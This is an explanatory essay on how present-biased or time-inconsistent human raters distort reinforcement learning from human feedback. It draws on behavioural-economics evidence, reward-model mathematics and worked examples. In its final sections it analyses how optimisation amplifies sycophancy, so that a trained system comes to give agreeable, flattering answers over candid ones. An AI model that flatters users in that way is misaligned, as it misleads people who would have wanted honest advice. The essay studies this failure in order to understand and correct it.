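# Learning from human feedback when raters are present-biased or time-inconsistent

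## What is a time-inconsistent rater, and how does human feedback train an AI system?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write a formula for, such as clarity or a kind tone. Most people can say which of two answers they prefer even when they couldn't write the better one themselves, so developers collect many of these judgments and train the system to produce more of the kind of answer people prefer. A rater is anyone whose judgment of an output becomes training data, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user pressing a thumbs-up button.

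Learning from human feedback assumes that people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. But people often rank the same options differently depending on when they choose. Suppose a founder decides on Sunday to get hard criticism of her business plan. On Tuesday, she compares two chatbot replies and picks the one full of praise. Developers who record only the Tuesday choice will train their system to praise. She is a time-inconsistent rater if her ranking changed only because the time of choosing changed. It might instead have changed because she was tired on Tuesday or had learned something since Sunday, which are different problems with different solutions.

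### From a verdict to a trained system

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual ways of collecting feedback. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks a preference on a graded scale. An early interface at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Consumer products sometimes show a user two replies side by side and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single reply. In a 2026 lecture, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert adds that almost everyone trains on comparisons and reduces each one to a chosen answer and a rejected answer, regardless of how strong the marked preference was. Some algorithms can also train a system on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since they need only a good or bad label on one answer.

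The next step is to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the answer's reward r. The link between rewards and verdicts is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a probability of one half. If answer A's reward is higher by 1, raters should pick it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 per cent. The formula can also be used to estimate the difference in rewards from raters' choices. If 70 per cent of raters pick A, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Developers rarely have enough verdicts on one pair to do this, so they adjust the network's parameters to make the recorded choices across the whole dataset as probable as possible.

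In the next step, optimisation, the AI system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the system towards answers that score higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the system drifts from the model it started as, because enough training against the reward model will otherwise produce bad answers that score well. Some methods skip the separate reward model and apply the same formula directly to the comparisons.

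The reward in the formula depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on when the rater judged, so a judgment at midnight and one the next morning are treated as two noisy measurements of the same fixed quantity. Lambert points out that this assumption came into reinforcement learning from control problems, where a given state and action do earn a fixed return, whereas human preferences change with experience. They can change even while an annotator labels a long series of examples, which the reward model treats as independent.

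Developers also have practical reasons to use on-the-spot feedback, which raters give during or just after an interaction, before they know its consequences. Training works best on judgments of the current model's own outputs. Lambert describes a typical contract with an annotation company as lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and warns that data that doesn't fit directly into the training pipeline often goes stale. If a developer waited three months to ask whether some advice had worked, the answers would be about a model that the team had already replaced.

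Developers no longer rely on human feedback alone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, reports that developers also generate training data from a written specification or "constitution" that sets out how the system should behave, though human feedback remains central. AI graders, models that compare answers in a rater's place, also make many of the comparisons, but according to Lambert nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models. In mathematics, a program can check which answer is correct, so no rater is needed.

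These additions change where time inconsistency can enter the training process. People who write a specification decide in advance and away from any one conversation, much as the founder did on Sunday. An AI grader doesn't have bad days, but one that learned from on-the-spot comparisons will reproduce whatever slant they had. Sharma and colleagues observe that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

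### Discounting and the preference reversal

Economists describe a person's attitude to delay with a discount function, d(t), which is the weight the person now puts on a benefit that arrives after a delay of t. *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2019) traces the three standard forms of this function to their sources.

- **Exponential discounting**, from Paul Samuelson in 1937: d(t) = δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1. Every extra day of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion.
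- **Hyperbolic discounting**, from the psychiatrist George Ainslie in 1975: d(t) = 1/(1 + kt). The weight falls steeply over the first days and slowly afterwards.
- **Quasi-hyperbolic discounting**, from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in 1968, which David Laibson made popular in 1997: d(0) = 1, and d(t) = βδ^t for every later period. The factor β, below 1, marks down everything that is not now.

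Extra weight on costs and benefits that arrive now, compared with all later ones, is present bias, and β is its simplest measure.

A standard example shows how the forms differ. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a person who prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, but prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days. The table gives the present value of each sum under illustrative parameters.

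| Discounting | $100 today | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 100 | 99 | 4.24 | 4.20 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 100 | 91.67 | 14.29 | 15.28 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 | 100 | 76.23 | 51.78 | 56.39 |

The exponential discounter takes the smaller sum both times. Delaying both payments by 30 days multiplies both values by δ^30, which cannot change their order. The hyperbolic discounter switches from the smaller sum to the larger when both payments are delayed, and would do so for any k above 0.1, because 110/(1 + k) is then less than 100, while 110/(1 + 31k) exceeds 100/(1 + 30k) whatever k is. In the quasi-hyperbolic case, β reduces both distant payments by the same factor and cancels out, but it reduces only tomorrow's payment in the near pair.

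As the table shows, an exponential discounter can choose the 100 dollars today, but only if δ is below about 0.91 per day. At that rate, a million dollars a year away is worth far less than a cent today. This absurd result is one reason economists looked for other discount curves.

The two answers do not yet contradict each other, since they concern different pairs of payments. The inconsistency appears on day 30, if the person who planned to wait for the 110 dollars takes the 100 instead. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that people often run together:

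- Stationarity: the ranking of two payments depends on the gap between them and not on how far off both are.
- Time invariance: the person's preferences do not change with the calendar date of the decision.
- Time consistency: the ranking of two dated payments stays the same as the date of evaluation moves.

Any two of these imply the third. If a person's choice reverses between the near pair and the far pair in one sitting, their preferences are not stationary. The reversal predicts that they will break their plan only if their preferences are otherwise the same a month later. Their preferences may change, since about half of the people who made time-inconsistent choices in Halevy's experiments had stationary preferences. Establishing that a rater is time-inconsistent therefore requires questioning them more than once, at different times.

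### Strotz's theorem

The result that started this literature predates the hyperbolic discount curve. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considered a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over a period, choosing the plan that looks best today but remaining free to reconsider it later. He asked whether the person will keep to the plan if their tastes and means turn out exactly as expected.

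In the best plan as seen today, one more unit of consumption has the same discounted value at every date; otherwise the person would gain by moving a unit from one date to another. When the person replans at a later date τ, the same condition holds, but date t now has weight d(t − τ) instead of d(t). The new plan matches what remains of the old one only if this shift leaves the relative weights of all future dates unchanged. That requires the discount function to fall by the same proportion in every unit of time, which only an exponential function does. In Strotz's example, a person in 1956 divides consumption between 1957 and 1958, and confirms the plan in 1957 if the relative importance of the two years has not changed.

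Any discount function other than an exponential one can lead a person to abandon a plan without having learned anything new. Present bias is therefore only one form of time inconsistency, though a common one. A rater who gives full weight to the coming week and none to anything after it would also be time-inconsistent.

The theorem applies only to weights that depend on delay alone. Drouhin shows that a person whose weights also depend on the calendar date can be time-consistent without discounting exponentially, provided that each weight is the product of one factor for the date of decision and another for the date of consumption. For example, someone who cares more about summer pleasures than winter ones, and does so in every month of the year, has no reason to revise a plan. Similarly, a user who prefers terse replies on workdays and chatty ones at weekends, and would say so on any day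 of the week, is not time-inconsistent, even though their ratings vary with time.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

A person's behaviour depends on their discount function and also on whether they foresee their own future present bias. A naive person does not foresee it, while a sophisticated person does and plans around it.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show the difference with a numerical example. Buying a gym membership has a value of −1, exercising in the next period has a value of −16, and the benefit in the period after that has a value of 30. A person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 initially values buying and then exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats staying at home at 0. Once the membership is paid for, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home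 looks better. The naive person buys the membership and never uses it, while the sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. Neither ends up exercising, though both ranked buying and then exercising highest at the start.

Evans and colleagues model the difference between naive and sophisticated agents as a difference in the delay each assumes when predicting its own later choices. A naive agent keeps counting delay from today, so it predicts tomorrow's choice as if the temptation will still be a day away. A sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, because the temptation will be immediate by then. In one of their simulated towns, the naive agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. The sophisticated agent takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

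Foreseeing one's own present bias, which economists call sophistication, does not always help. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish activities with immediate costs from those with immediate rewards. Naive people put off the costly ones, and sophistication reduces the delay. When the rewards are immediate, people act too soon, and sophistication makes this worse because a person who expects to give in tomorrow sees less point in holding out today.

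Strotz described two ways in which a person who knows they are time-inconsistent can respond. They can choose the best plan that they will actually carry out, or they can precommit by removing future options or attaching a penalty to them, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. A student who gives a chatbot a standing instruction never to write her essays for her has precommitted, and she may well press thumbs-down when it refuses on the night before a deadline. Strotz expected people who precommit to regret it in the moment, since a commitment that nobody ever regretted would have no purpose. The student's thumbs-down is therefore poor evidence that the instruction was a mistake, but a reward model fitted to it will still treat it as evidence against refusing.

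### Why a later judgment can differ from an earlier one

Suppose the critical reply causes the founder 4 units of discomfort when she reads it and brings 6 units of benefit some weeks later, while the praise has neither effect. She discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. On Sunday, both effects of criticism are in the future, so she values it at 0.5 × (−4 + 6) = 1 and wants it. On Tuesday, the discomfort is immediate but the benefit is still in the future, so she values criticism at −4 + 0.5 × 6 = −1 and picks the praise, even though only the time of her choice has changed.

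The calculation treats her rating as a choice about which reply to receive, the kind of choice economists built these models to describe. But a rater who has already read both replies is partly judging a past experience, and some of the sting has passed. Applying the models to ratings therefore requires a further assumption, that people rate higher the reply that is better to receive at that moment. This assumption is plausible, but it does not follow from the discounting formulas.

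Now suppose she had slept badly before Tuesday or had just come out of an argument, and would have picked the criticism after a quiet night. In this case *her state changed*, and her verdict reflects her mood, hunger or fatigue. People are also bad at allowing for such states in advance, because they tend to assume their future tastes will resemble their present ones, an error psychologists and economists call projection bias.

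Or suppose that on Tuesday she noticed that the critical reply had misread her market. She would be right to change her mind. So would a founder who enjoyed the praise, launched the business, watched it fail for the reasons in the other reply and then wished she had chosen differently. From the start, Strotz excluded such changes from time-inconsistency because they come from learning something new. Drouhin's definition also excludes them, since it calls a person time-consistent if, without new information, the date of the decision makes no difference to the choice.

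It is hard to tell the cases apart from ratings alone. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, offers a rule of thumb for one of them. A person who has just eaten a salad may want a burger today and a salad next week, but across many people such changes of taste should vary in direction, whereas impatience consistently favors the immediate reward. The rule fails when raters tend to be in the same state, as they would be if most users of a companion chatbot came to it lonely and late in the evening.

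Learning makes time inconsistency even harder to identify. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, analyse studies that ask people to choose in advance and then ask again after they may have received new information. For preferences with a single peak, where options get worse the further they lie from a person's favourite, researchers can rule out time consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one. Such complete reversals are rare. If most, but not all, users who asked for candour in advance later prefer flattery, they may still be time-consistent people who learned something in between. Strack and Taubinsky find that researchers can identify time inconsistency when they can put a price on people's preferences between the options, which thumbs-up buttons do not allow.

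The remedy depends on why the founder's choice changed. If the moment of choice moved, more facts or more sleep will not help, and she would pick the praise again the following Tuesday. Developers would have to ask her while both the benefits and the drawbacks are still in the future, or estimate β and correct for it. If her state changed, they could ask on several occasions and average her answers, since a single question in advance might just capture a different mood. If she learned something, the remedy is to show raters the relevant facts or wait for the outcome. Correcting for β would then do harm, because it would treat ignorance as impatience.

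A month after the event, the discomfort is over, the mood has passed and the rater knows the result. Because any of these changes can affect the rating, the gap between immediate and later feedback does not by itself give an estimate of present bias. To isolate present bias, a researcher would have to show people the full text of both replies in advance, ask which one they want to receive, and ask again at the moment of delivery, at the same time of day and with no new information.

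## How strong is the evidence that people choose differently for now than for later?

People tend to choose healthier food, more serious films and more work for next week than they choose for today. Researchers have found this pattern in laboratories and in ordinary life, though it is much weaker when the reward is money. They disagree about its cause. Explanations include present bias, unforeseeable moods and difficulty in working out what a delayed reward is worth.

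### A snack next week and a snack now

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered a free snack to 200 employees at banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam, and promised to bring it in a week. The employees could choose fruit (an apple or a banana) or junk food (crisps, nuts or a chocolate bar). On the day of delivery, the researchers unexpectedly let everyone choose again.

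A week ahead, 101 of the 200 participants asked for junk food, but on the day 83 per cent took it. About 70 of the 99 who had asked for fruit switched to junk food, while only about five switched the other way. Some participants felt obliged to keep their first choice until the researchers assured them that they could have anything, so switching might have been even more common without this feeling.

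The researchers also varied hunger by visiting either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, with 50 people in each combination. The table shows the share who chose junk food. The figures for the day itself are approximations calculated from the switching rates.

| State when choosing ahead | State on the day | Junk food, a week ahead | Junk food, on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
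| Satisfied | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Satisfied | 44% | 82% |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 26% | 70% |

The people in the bottom row had just eaten lunch both times, so a change in hunger probably doesn't explain the rise from 26 to 70 per cent. They could also use their current hunger to predict how hungry they would be later. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers know exactly how strong the craving is, but they expect to show more self-control later than they are willing to show now.

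### Projection bias

People's hunger when they chose a snack also affected their choice. Everyone in the first two rows of the table expected to receive the snack late in the afternoon, when they would be hungry, so how hungry they were when choosing a week earlier should have made no difference. Yet 78 per cent of those who chose while hungry asked for junk food, against 56 per cent of those who chose after lunch. Among people who expected the snack after lunch, the figures were 44 and 26 per cent. Both gaps are signs of projection bias.

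The participants did not ignore the future altogether. Whatever their current state, they asked for junk food more often if they expected to be hungry when it came. Economists usually describe such a forecast as a weighted average:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the current state

If α is 0, the person forecasts perfectly, and if it is 1, they assume they will feel just as they do now. In Read and van Leeuwen's regression, the coefficient was 0.32 on future hunger and 0.19 on current hunger. If these measure the two weights, α is about 0.37. This estimate is rough because the difference between the coefficients was not statistically significant.

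Badger and colleagues (2007) measured projection bias and present bias in one experiment, which Crawford (2015) describes in *Present-Bias and Time-Inconsistency I*. They asked 13 people with long-standing heroin addictions how much they would pay for an extra dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Participants would always receive the extra dose when their craving was low, even if it was high when they answered. Just after a regular dose, they offered 35 dollars for an extra dose in five days and 50 dollars for one that day. Two hours before a regular dose was due, they offered 60 and 75 dollars. Craving when answering (projection bias) therefore added 25 dollars to the offers, and immediacy (present bias) added 15. The amounts are imprecise because the sample was so small, but they show that the two biases can add up.

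### Films, gyms and phones

In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) gave people real choices among 24 films, some light, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and some demanding, such as *Schindler's List*. When choosing for that evening, 66 per cent picked a light film, compared with 37 per cent when choosing for a week later and 29 per cent for two weeks later. Part of the difference may come from a liking for variety rather than from timing, since people who choose three films at once may include a serious one to vary the set. Participants did mix light and demanding films more when they chose all their films together. They also had no chance to revise their choices, so the experiment did not test whether people abandon their plans.

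*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) analysed four months of rental records from Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to customers. The 4,474 customers paid a flat monthly fee and could keep three films at a time for as long as they liked. They therefore ordered films for the future but decided on the night which one to watch. A separate group of 145 people scored films for how much viewers would want to watch them and how much they should watch them.

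Customers took longer to return films they "should" watch than films they would rather watch. When they ordered a "should" film before one they would rather watch, they were also more likely to return the second film first, but the probability rose by only 1.3 per cent from a baseline of 12 per cent. The extra time they kept "should" films shrank as they gained experience with the service. Milkman and colleagues take this as evidence of a bias that people learn to manage, since experience should not have changed the habit if customers had good reasons to put off watching documentaries.

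Gym contracts show something similar with larger sums. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed members of several health clubs over three years. By Crawford's approximate figures, members on a monthly contract paid 75 dollars a month and went four times, or about 19 dollars a visit, when they could have paid 10. Many were also slow to cancel after they stopped going. Present bias alone cannot explain this, since members who knew they were present-biased would have paid by the visit. These members must have been naive about their present bias or too optimistic about their free time.

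Shapiro (2005) found that households on food stamps ate 10 to 15 per cent fewer calories at the end of the month than at the beginning. An exponential discounter would behave like this only if they valued a benefit a year away at 23 per cent of the same benefit today. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with a daily β of 0.91 would do so with no further discounting.

The field study closest to chatbot use is *Digital Addiction* (2022), in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Participants given an app that let them limit their own future screen time used their phones substantially less. Others were temporarily paid to cut their social media use, and they continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that the use was partly habit. Using a model fitted to these results, the researchers estimate that self-control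 problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. That estimate depends on the model, unlike the fall in screen time, which is an experimental result.

### Why money and effort give different answers

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) compared choices about money with choices about work in one group of people. According to Bushong (2022) in *Applications of Present Bias*, the researchers recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks to transcribe blurry Greek letters, a task chosen for its dullness. In the first week, participants divided a quantity of work between the second and third weeks. In the second week, when some of the work was due immediately, they divided it again. They then had to carry out one of their decisions, picked at random.

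When the work was due that day, participants put off more of it than they had planned to. Their choices about payments showed only weak present bias. Participants' β for work was almost uncorrelated with their β for money, so the two measures can hardly reflect a single trait.

Discounting applies to experiences, and people don't necessarily enjoy what money buys on the day they receive it. Someone with savings or a credit card can wait for a larger, later payment and still go out to dinner tonight. Their choice between the two payments then depends on interest rates and on how short of cash they are. In an experiment by Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales, more than half of the people who chose an immediate cheque over a larger one in two weeks waited more than two weeks to cash it. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, conclude that factors other than time preference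 partly drive choices between dated payments. Work is different because people experience the tedium of a task, such as transcribing letters, while they do it.

Money experiments may also miss present bias because their "immediate" payments are not immediate. Many researchers delayed the first payment slightly to make early and late payments equally convenient. *How Soon is Now?* tested whether such delays hide present bias. Some of its 494 participants in Kenya received payment straight after the session, and others at the close of the business day. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, found more present bias in studies that paid by the end of the session than in those that promised payment within the day.

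Imai and colleagues collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In all of these articles, people divided a budget between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates, which lets researchers estimate β, δ and the curvature of the person's utility together. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, is more recent and covers 86 studies.

| Meta-analysis | Reward | Average β |
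|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | Money | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Imai and colleagues | Effort | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* | Money | 0.94 (95% interval 0.91 to 0.97) |
| *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* | Non-monetary rewards | 0.75 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.86) |

The ranges for Imai and colleagues come from two ways of averaging. The second meta-analysis adjusts its monetary figures for selective reporting, which would exaggerate present bias if researchers tended not to publish studies that found none. It found no sign of selective reporting for non-monetary rewards. Among these, effort showed less present bias than food and other real consumption.

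The evidence on effort is less secure than it looks. It consists of 24 estimates from nine studies, and the less precise estimates tend to show more present bias, as one would expect if weak results went unpublished. One correction for this gave an average of 0.99, or almost no present bias, while two others gave 0.90 and 0.93. Most experiments also compare near and far choices in a single session because, as Cheung (2024) notes in *Time Preference*, asking again later is harder to organise and risks losing participants.

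Present bias is not always weaker for money than for other rewards. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, followed 697 low-income high-school students in China and found strong present bias for both money and food. The two measures were moderately correlated, and the money measure better predicted the students' behaviour outside the experiment. Present bias for money was probably strong because teenagers with little money and no credit soon spend what they receive, so a payment is almost like a treat.

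### Could time-consistent people make these choices?

All these studies treat a systematic change of mind as a sign of time inconsistency. Strack and Taubinsky prove that such changes can establish little, and they explain how consistent people could produce something like the snack results. Suppose that on any day a person has a one-in-five chance of feeling so full that fruit is 5 units better than junk food, and that otherwise junk food is 1 unit better. A week ahead, the expected advantage of junk food is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the person asks for fruit. On the day, four people in five are not that full and take the junk food.

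This explanation also fits the higher share of fruit among people who had just had lunch, but only if the minority who feel full care five times as much about which snack they get as everyone else does. That is hard to believe when office workers are choosing between snacks such as a Mars bar and fruit. Still, the researchers cannot rule it out, because they recorded which snack each person took but not how much each person cared.

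Strack and Taubinsky make the same point about work. Suppose people plan to split a task evenly between two days but do an average of only 45 per cent of it on the first, roughly as in the Berkeley experiment. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the usual formula gives β = 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. This assumes that how unpleasant the work feels on one day is unrelated to how it feels on the other, and that people know both on the first day. If the first day's unpleasantness instead carries over to the second, β is 1.53 (a bias towards the future) when it grows and 0.56 when it fades. With costs that rise with the cube of effort, the corresponding figures are 8.17 and 0.15, and all five values fit the imagined data exactly.

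Strack and Taubinsky's objection also covers mistaken forecasts. People who underestimate how long a job will take, or wrongly expect to be less busy next week, will revise their plans in the same direction as people with present bias. In the Berkeley experiment, 59 per cent of participants accepted a free offer that made their earlier plan more likely to count, which suggests that they expected to be tempted. But Strack and Taubinsky show that combining such decisions with the record of revised choices does not solve the problem. They also calculate that stable differences in people's time preferences explain only a small fraction of the variation in how plans change, so day-to-day circumstances probably matter a great deal.

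Researchers can learn more if they can measure people's choices against something whose value stays the same between the plan and the moment of choice. Money paid well after the work is finished can serve as that measure, because its value to the worker is unlikely to change in the meantime. Strack and Taubinsky consider this plausible for an experiment by Augenblick and Rabin (2019), who asked people how many tasks they would do at various rates of pay, on the same day and on later days. All the pay came a week after the last working day.

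According to Bushong, people chose 5.7 fewer tasks for the present than for the future, but about the same number for near and distant future days. This fits quasi-hyperbolic discounting better than hyperbolic discounting, under which people would choose fewer tasks for nearer days. When participants predicted how much work they would later choose to do, their predictions matched their plans for future work rather than their eventual choices, so on average they were naive about their present bias. The experiment used only one kind of tedious work, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about food or films, but it is better evidence of present bias than the more dramatic results with snacks.

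### Preferences or mistakes?

Another challenge is that discount rates that fall with longer delays may not reflect hyperbolic preferences, although economists have usually taken them as evidence of such preferences. In a survey by Richard Thaler (1981), people offered 15 dollars now typically wanted 20 dollars to wait a month and 100 dollars to wait ten years. The first answer implies a discount rate of 345 per cent a year and the second 19 per cent. A patient person might give the same answers if they had no idea how to value a ten-year delay and settled on a number that sounded reasonable.

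Enke, Graeber and Oprea found in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023) that mistakes in valuing delayed payments account for much of the hyperbolic pattern. The pattern was stronger in people who answered the same question differently the second time and in those who were unsure of their answers. Making the questions harder also strengthened it. In another test, participants valued payments that involved no waiting but shrank repeatedly by a known percentage, a calculation much like discounting over many periods, and they made nearly the same errors. Even people with exponential preferences would therefore often appear hyperbolic in experiments with money.

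The argument is less persuasive for snacks and work. In Amsterdam, both snacks arrived at the same moment, so nobody had to compare two delays or apply a percentage repeatedly. Difficulty with arithmetic also doesn't explain why people who have just had lunch would ask for an apple and then take crisps. In Augenblick and Rabin's experiment, the pay came on the same date whichever day people worked. People might still misjudge how tired or busy they will be next week, but that is an error about circumstances rather than discounting.

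If apparent present bias comes partly from arithmetic errors, it needs a different remedy. A developer who estimates β from choices about money and uses it to correct people's ratings might be correcting for those errors rather than for present bias.

### What carries over to text and video

A flattering reply or a gripping video is more like a bag of crisps than a payment, because the enjoyment comes at once and the harm, perhaps a bad decision or a lost evening, comes later. Read and van Leeuwen give a numerical example that fits this case. Suppose a critical reply is worth 25 units now and 200 later, while a flattering one is worth 100 now and 100 later. Well in advance, the critical reply is worth more, by 225 to 200. At the moment of reading, the later units are multiplied by β, so the flattering reply is worth more if 100 + 100β exceeds 25 + 200β, which happens when β is below 0.75.

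An immediate pleasure reverses someone's preference only if it is worth less than the later loss it causes but more than β times that loss. At an average β of 0.75, a pleasure worth half the later loss would not tempt the average person. The founder who wanted criticism on Sunday would have kept to her plan at any β above two-thirds, so she needed more present bias than that average. Two-thirds is also the average β for non-monetary rewards. At the average for money, 0.94, she would easily have chosen the criticism. Measured present bias should therefore mainly affect close calls. These may be common when a rater compares two fairly good replies, and individual raters may have a β far from the average.

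The snack and film experiments apply best to ordinary users, who experience both the immediate pleasure and the later downside. A paid annotator judging replies to someone else's question may experience neither. The experiments with dull work are a closer parallel for annotators, who immediately feel the effort of checking a long answer. Present bias may persist even when the rater has nothing to gain or lose, since Cheung reports a meta-analysis in which hypothetical rewards produced about as much of it as real ones.

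Projection bias also occurs with feelings that media are good at producing, such as curiosity. In an experiment that Read and van Leeuwen describe, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general-knowledge quiz. Those who chose before seeing the questions were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had already tried the quiz and become curious. Someone who says in advance that they don't want cliffhangers may likewise underestimate how curious they will be when an episode stops mid-scene.

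The period people treat as "now" might be short. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Augenblick (2018) in which a delay of a few hours reduced present bias substantially. If the same is true of ratings, asking for them in the evening instead of straight after a conversation could remove some of the bias. But time does not always make people favour the more virtuous option. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, people who had chosen work over pleasure regretted it more as time passed. Someone might therefore regret an evening of silly videos the next morning but remember it fondly a few years later.

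## How does a preference for the present distort what a reward model learns?

Present-biased raters undervalue benefits that come later, and a reward model fitted to their immediate feedback learns to do the same. Often the better answer still scores higher than the worse one, but by a smaller margin. Sometimes the worse answer scores higher, and further training then makes that answer far more common.

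### One rater, two answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to lend his brother a large sum. An agreeable answer gives him 2 units of value now and nothing later. A candid answer gives him 1 unit now and 2 later, when it spares him a bad loan. He discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.4 and δ = 1.

If a rater compares the answers on the spot, the agreeable one is worth 2 to him and the candid one is worth 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8, because he discounts its later benefit by β = 0.4. By the Bradley-Terry formula, he picks the agreeable answer 55 per cent of the time. If he decides beforehand which answer to receive, all the benefits are in the future, so β reduces both totals, to 0.8 for the agreeable answer and 1.2 for the candid one. He then picks the candid answer 60 per cent of the time.

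| When he judges | Agreeable answer | Candid answer | More likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 2 | 1.8 | Agreeable, 55% |
| In advance | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | Candid, 60% |
| At any time, without present bias | 2 | 3 | Candid, 73% |

Asking raters in advance gives the right order but understates the difference between the answers as 0.4 instead of 1. A developer would therefore need more of these judgments to be sure that the candid answer's lead wasn't due to chance.

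A β of 0.4 is low. The average for non-monetary rewards in the larger meta-analysis was 0.75, and the agreeable answer comes out ahead only if β is below 0.5. At 0.75 the rater values the candid answer at 2.5 and picks it 62 per cent of the time, so the reward model ranks the two answers correctly but halves the candid answer's lead. The smaller lead can still do harm. If the candid answer were also clumsily written, lowering its immediate value by 0.7 units, it would still be the better answer, with a full value of 2.3, but the rater would value it at 1.8 and tend to pick the agreeable one.

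### Why more raters don't help

The Bradley-Terry formula allows for raters who make mistakes, and with enough ratings random mistakes cancel out. Present bias doesn't, because it pushes every rater the same way. Suppose a developer polls many people like this user and picks the answer most of them prefer. With 11 raters the agreeable answer wins about 63 per cent of the time, with 101 about 84 per cent, and with 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent. The fitted difference in rewards settles at 0.2, the difference the raters feel when they rate.

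Some versions of the formula multiply the difference in rewards by a reliability parameter, which is lower for more careless raters. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that developers usually fix one value for everybody, which treats all human error as uniform noise. Lowering the parameter moves every predicted probability towards one half but never past it. If the agreeable answer has a true value of 2 and the other answer has a true value of 3, no positive setting predicts that most raters will pick the agreeable one. When most raters do pick it, a reward model can fit their ratings only by giving that answer the higher reward.

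*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) illustrates the same difficulty with an imaginary "smart" pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so she has always bought only a few small bags. The pantry's software records how fast she eats them and orders larger ones. More data would improve its predictions of what she will eat, but not its estimate of what she wants to have in the house.

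They also describe an audit of Facebook that found a similar error in a real system. The algorithm that ranks posts gave lower positions to posts by friends of another race (in the United States) or religion (in India), even though users said they valued these posts about as much as those by friends of their own group. The audit found no such pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, where users choose more deliberately, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version. Haste caused this error, rather than present bias, but in both cases an algorithm learns from what people do in the moment and reproduces it.

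### How optimisation enlarges the error

A reward difference of 0.2 looks harmless, since it corresponds to a 55–45 split among raters. The trained system's answers can be far more lopsided. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised case with unlimited data and perfect training. The trained system then gives each answer with a probability proportional to

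(original probability) × exp(s × reward)

where s is the strength of optimisation. (They call it β, but it has nothing to do with present bias.) The table applies this to a system that originally gives the two answers equally often.

| Strength s | Agreeable answer, after training on on-the-spot feedback | Candid answer, after training on advance choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
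| 5 | 73% | 88% |
| 10 | 88% | 98% |
| 20 | 98% | over 99.9% |

At a strength of 10, a user who would have asked for candour beforehand gets the agreeable answer almost nine times in ten. Best-of-N sampling, another common method, drafts several answers and returns the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. With four drafts, each equally likely to be agreeable or candid, the user sees a candid answer only if all four are candid, which happens one time in 16. In this example, a reward difference of 0.2 does as much damage as a difference of 20. The rewards of real answers vary for many other reasons, so a small difference would matter less.

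The result also depends on how often the system gave the agreeable answer before training. If it did so only 1 per cent of the time, training at a strength of 10 raises this to about 7 per cent.

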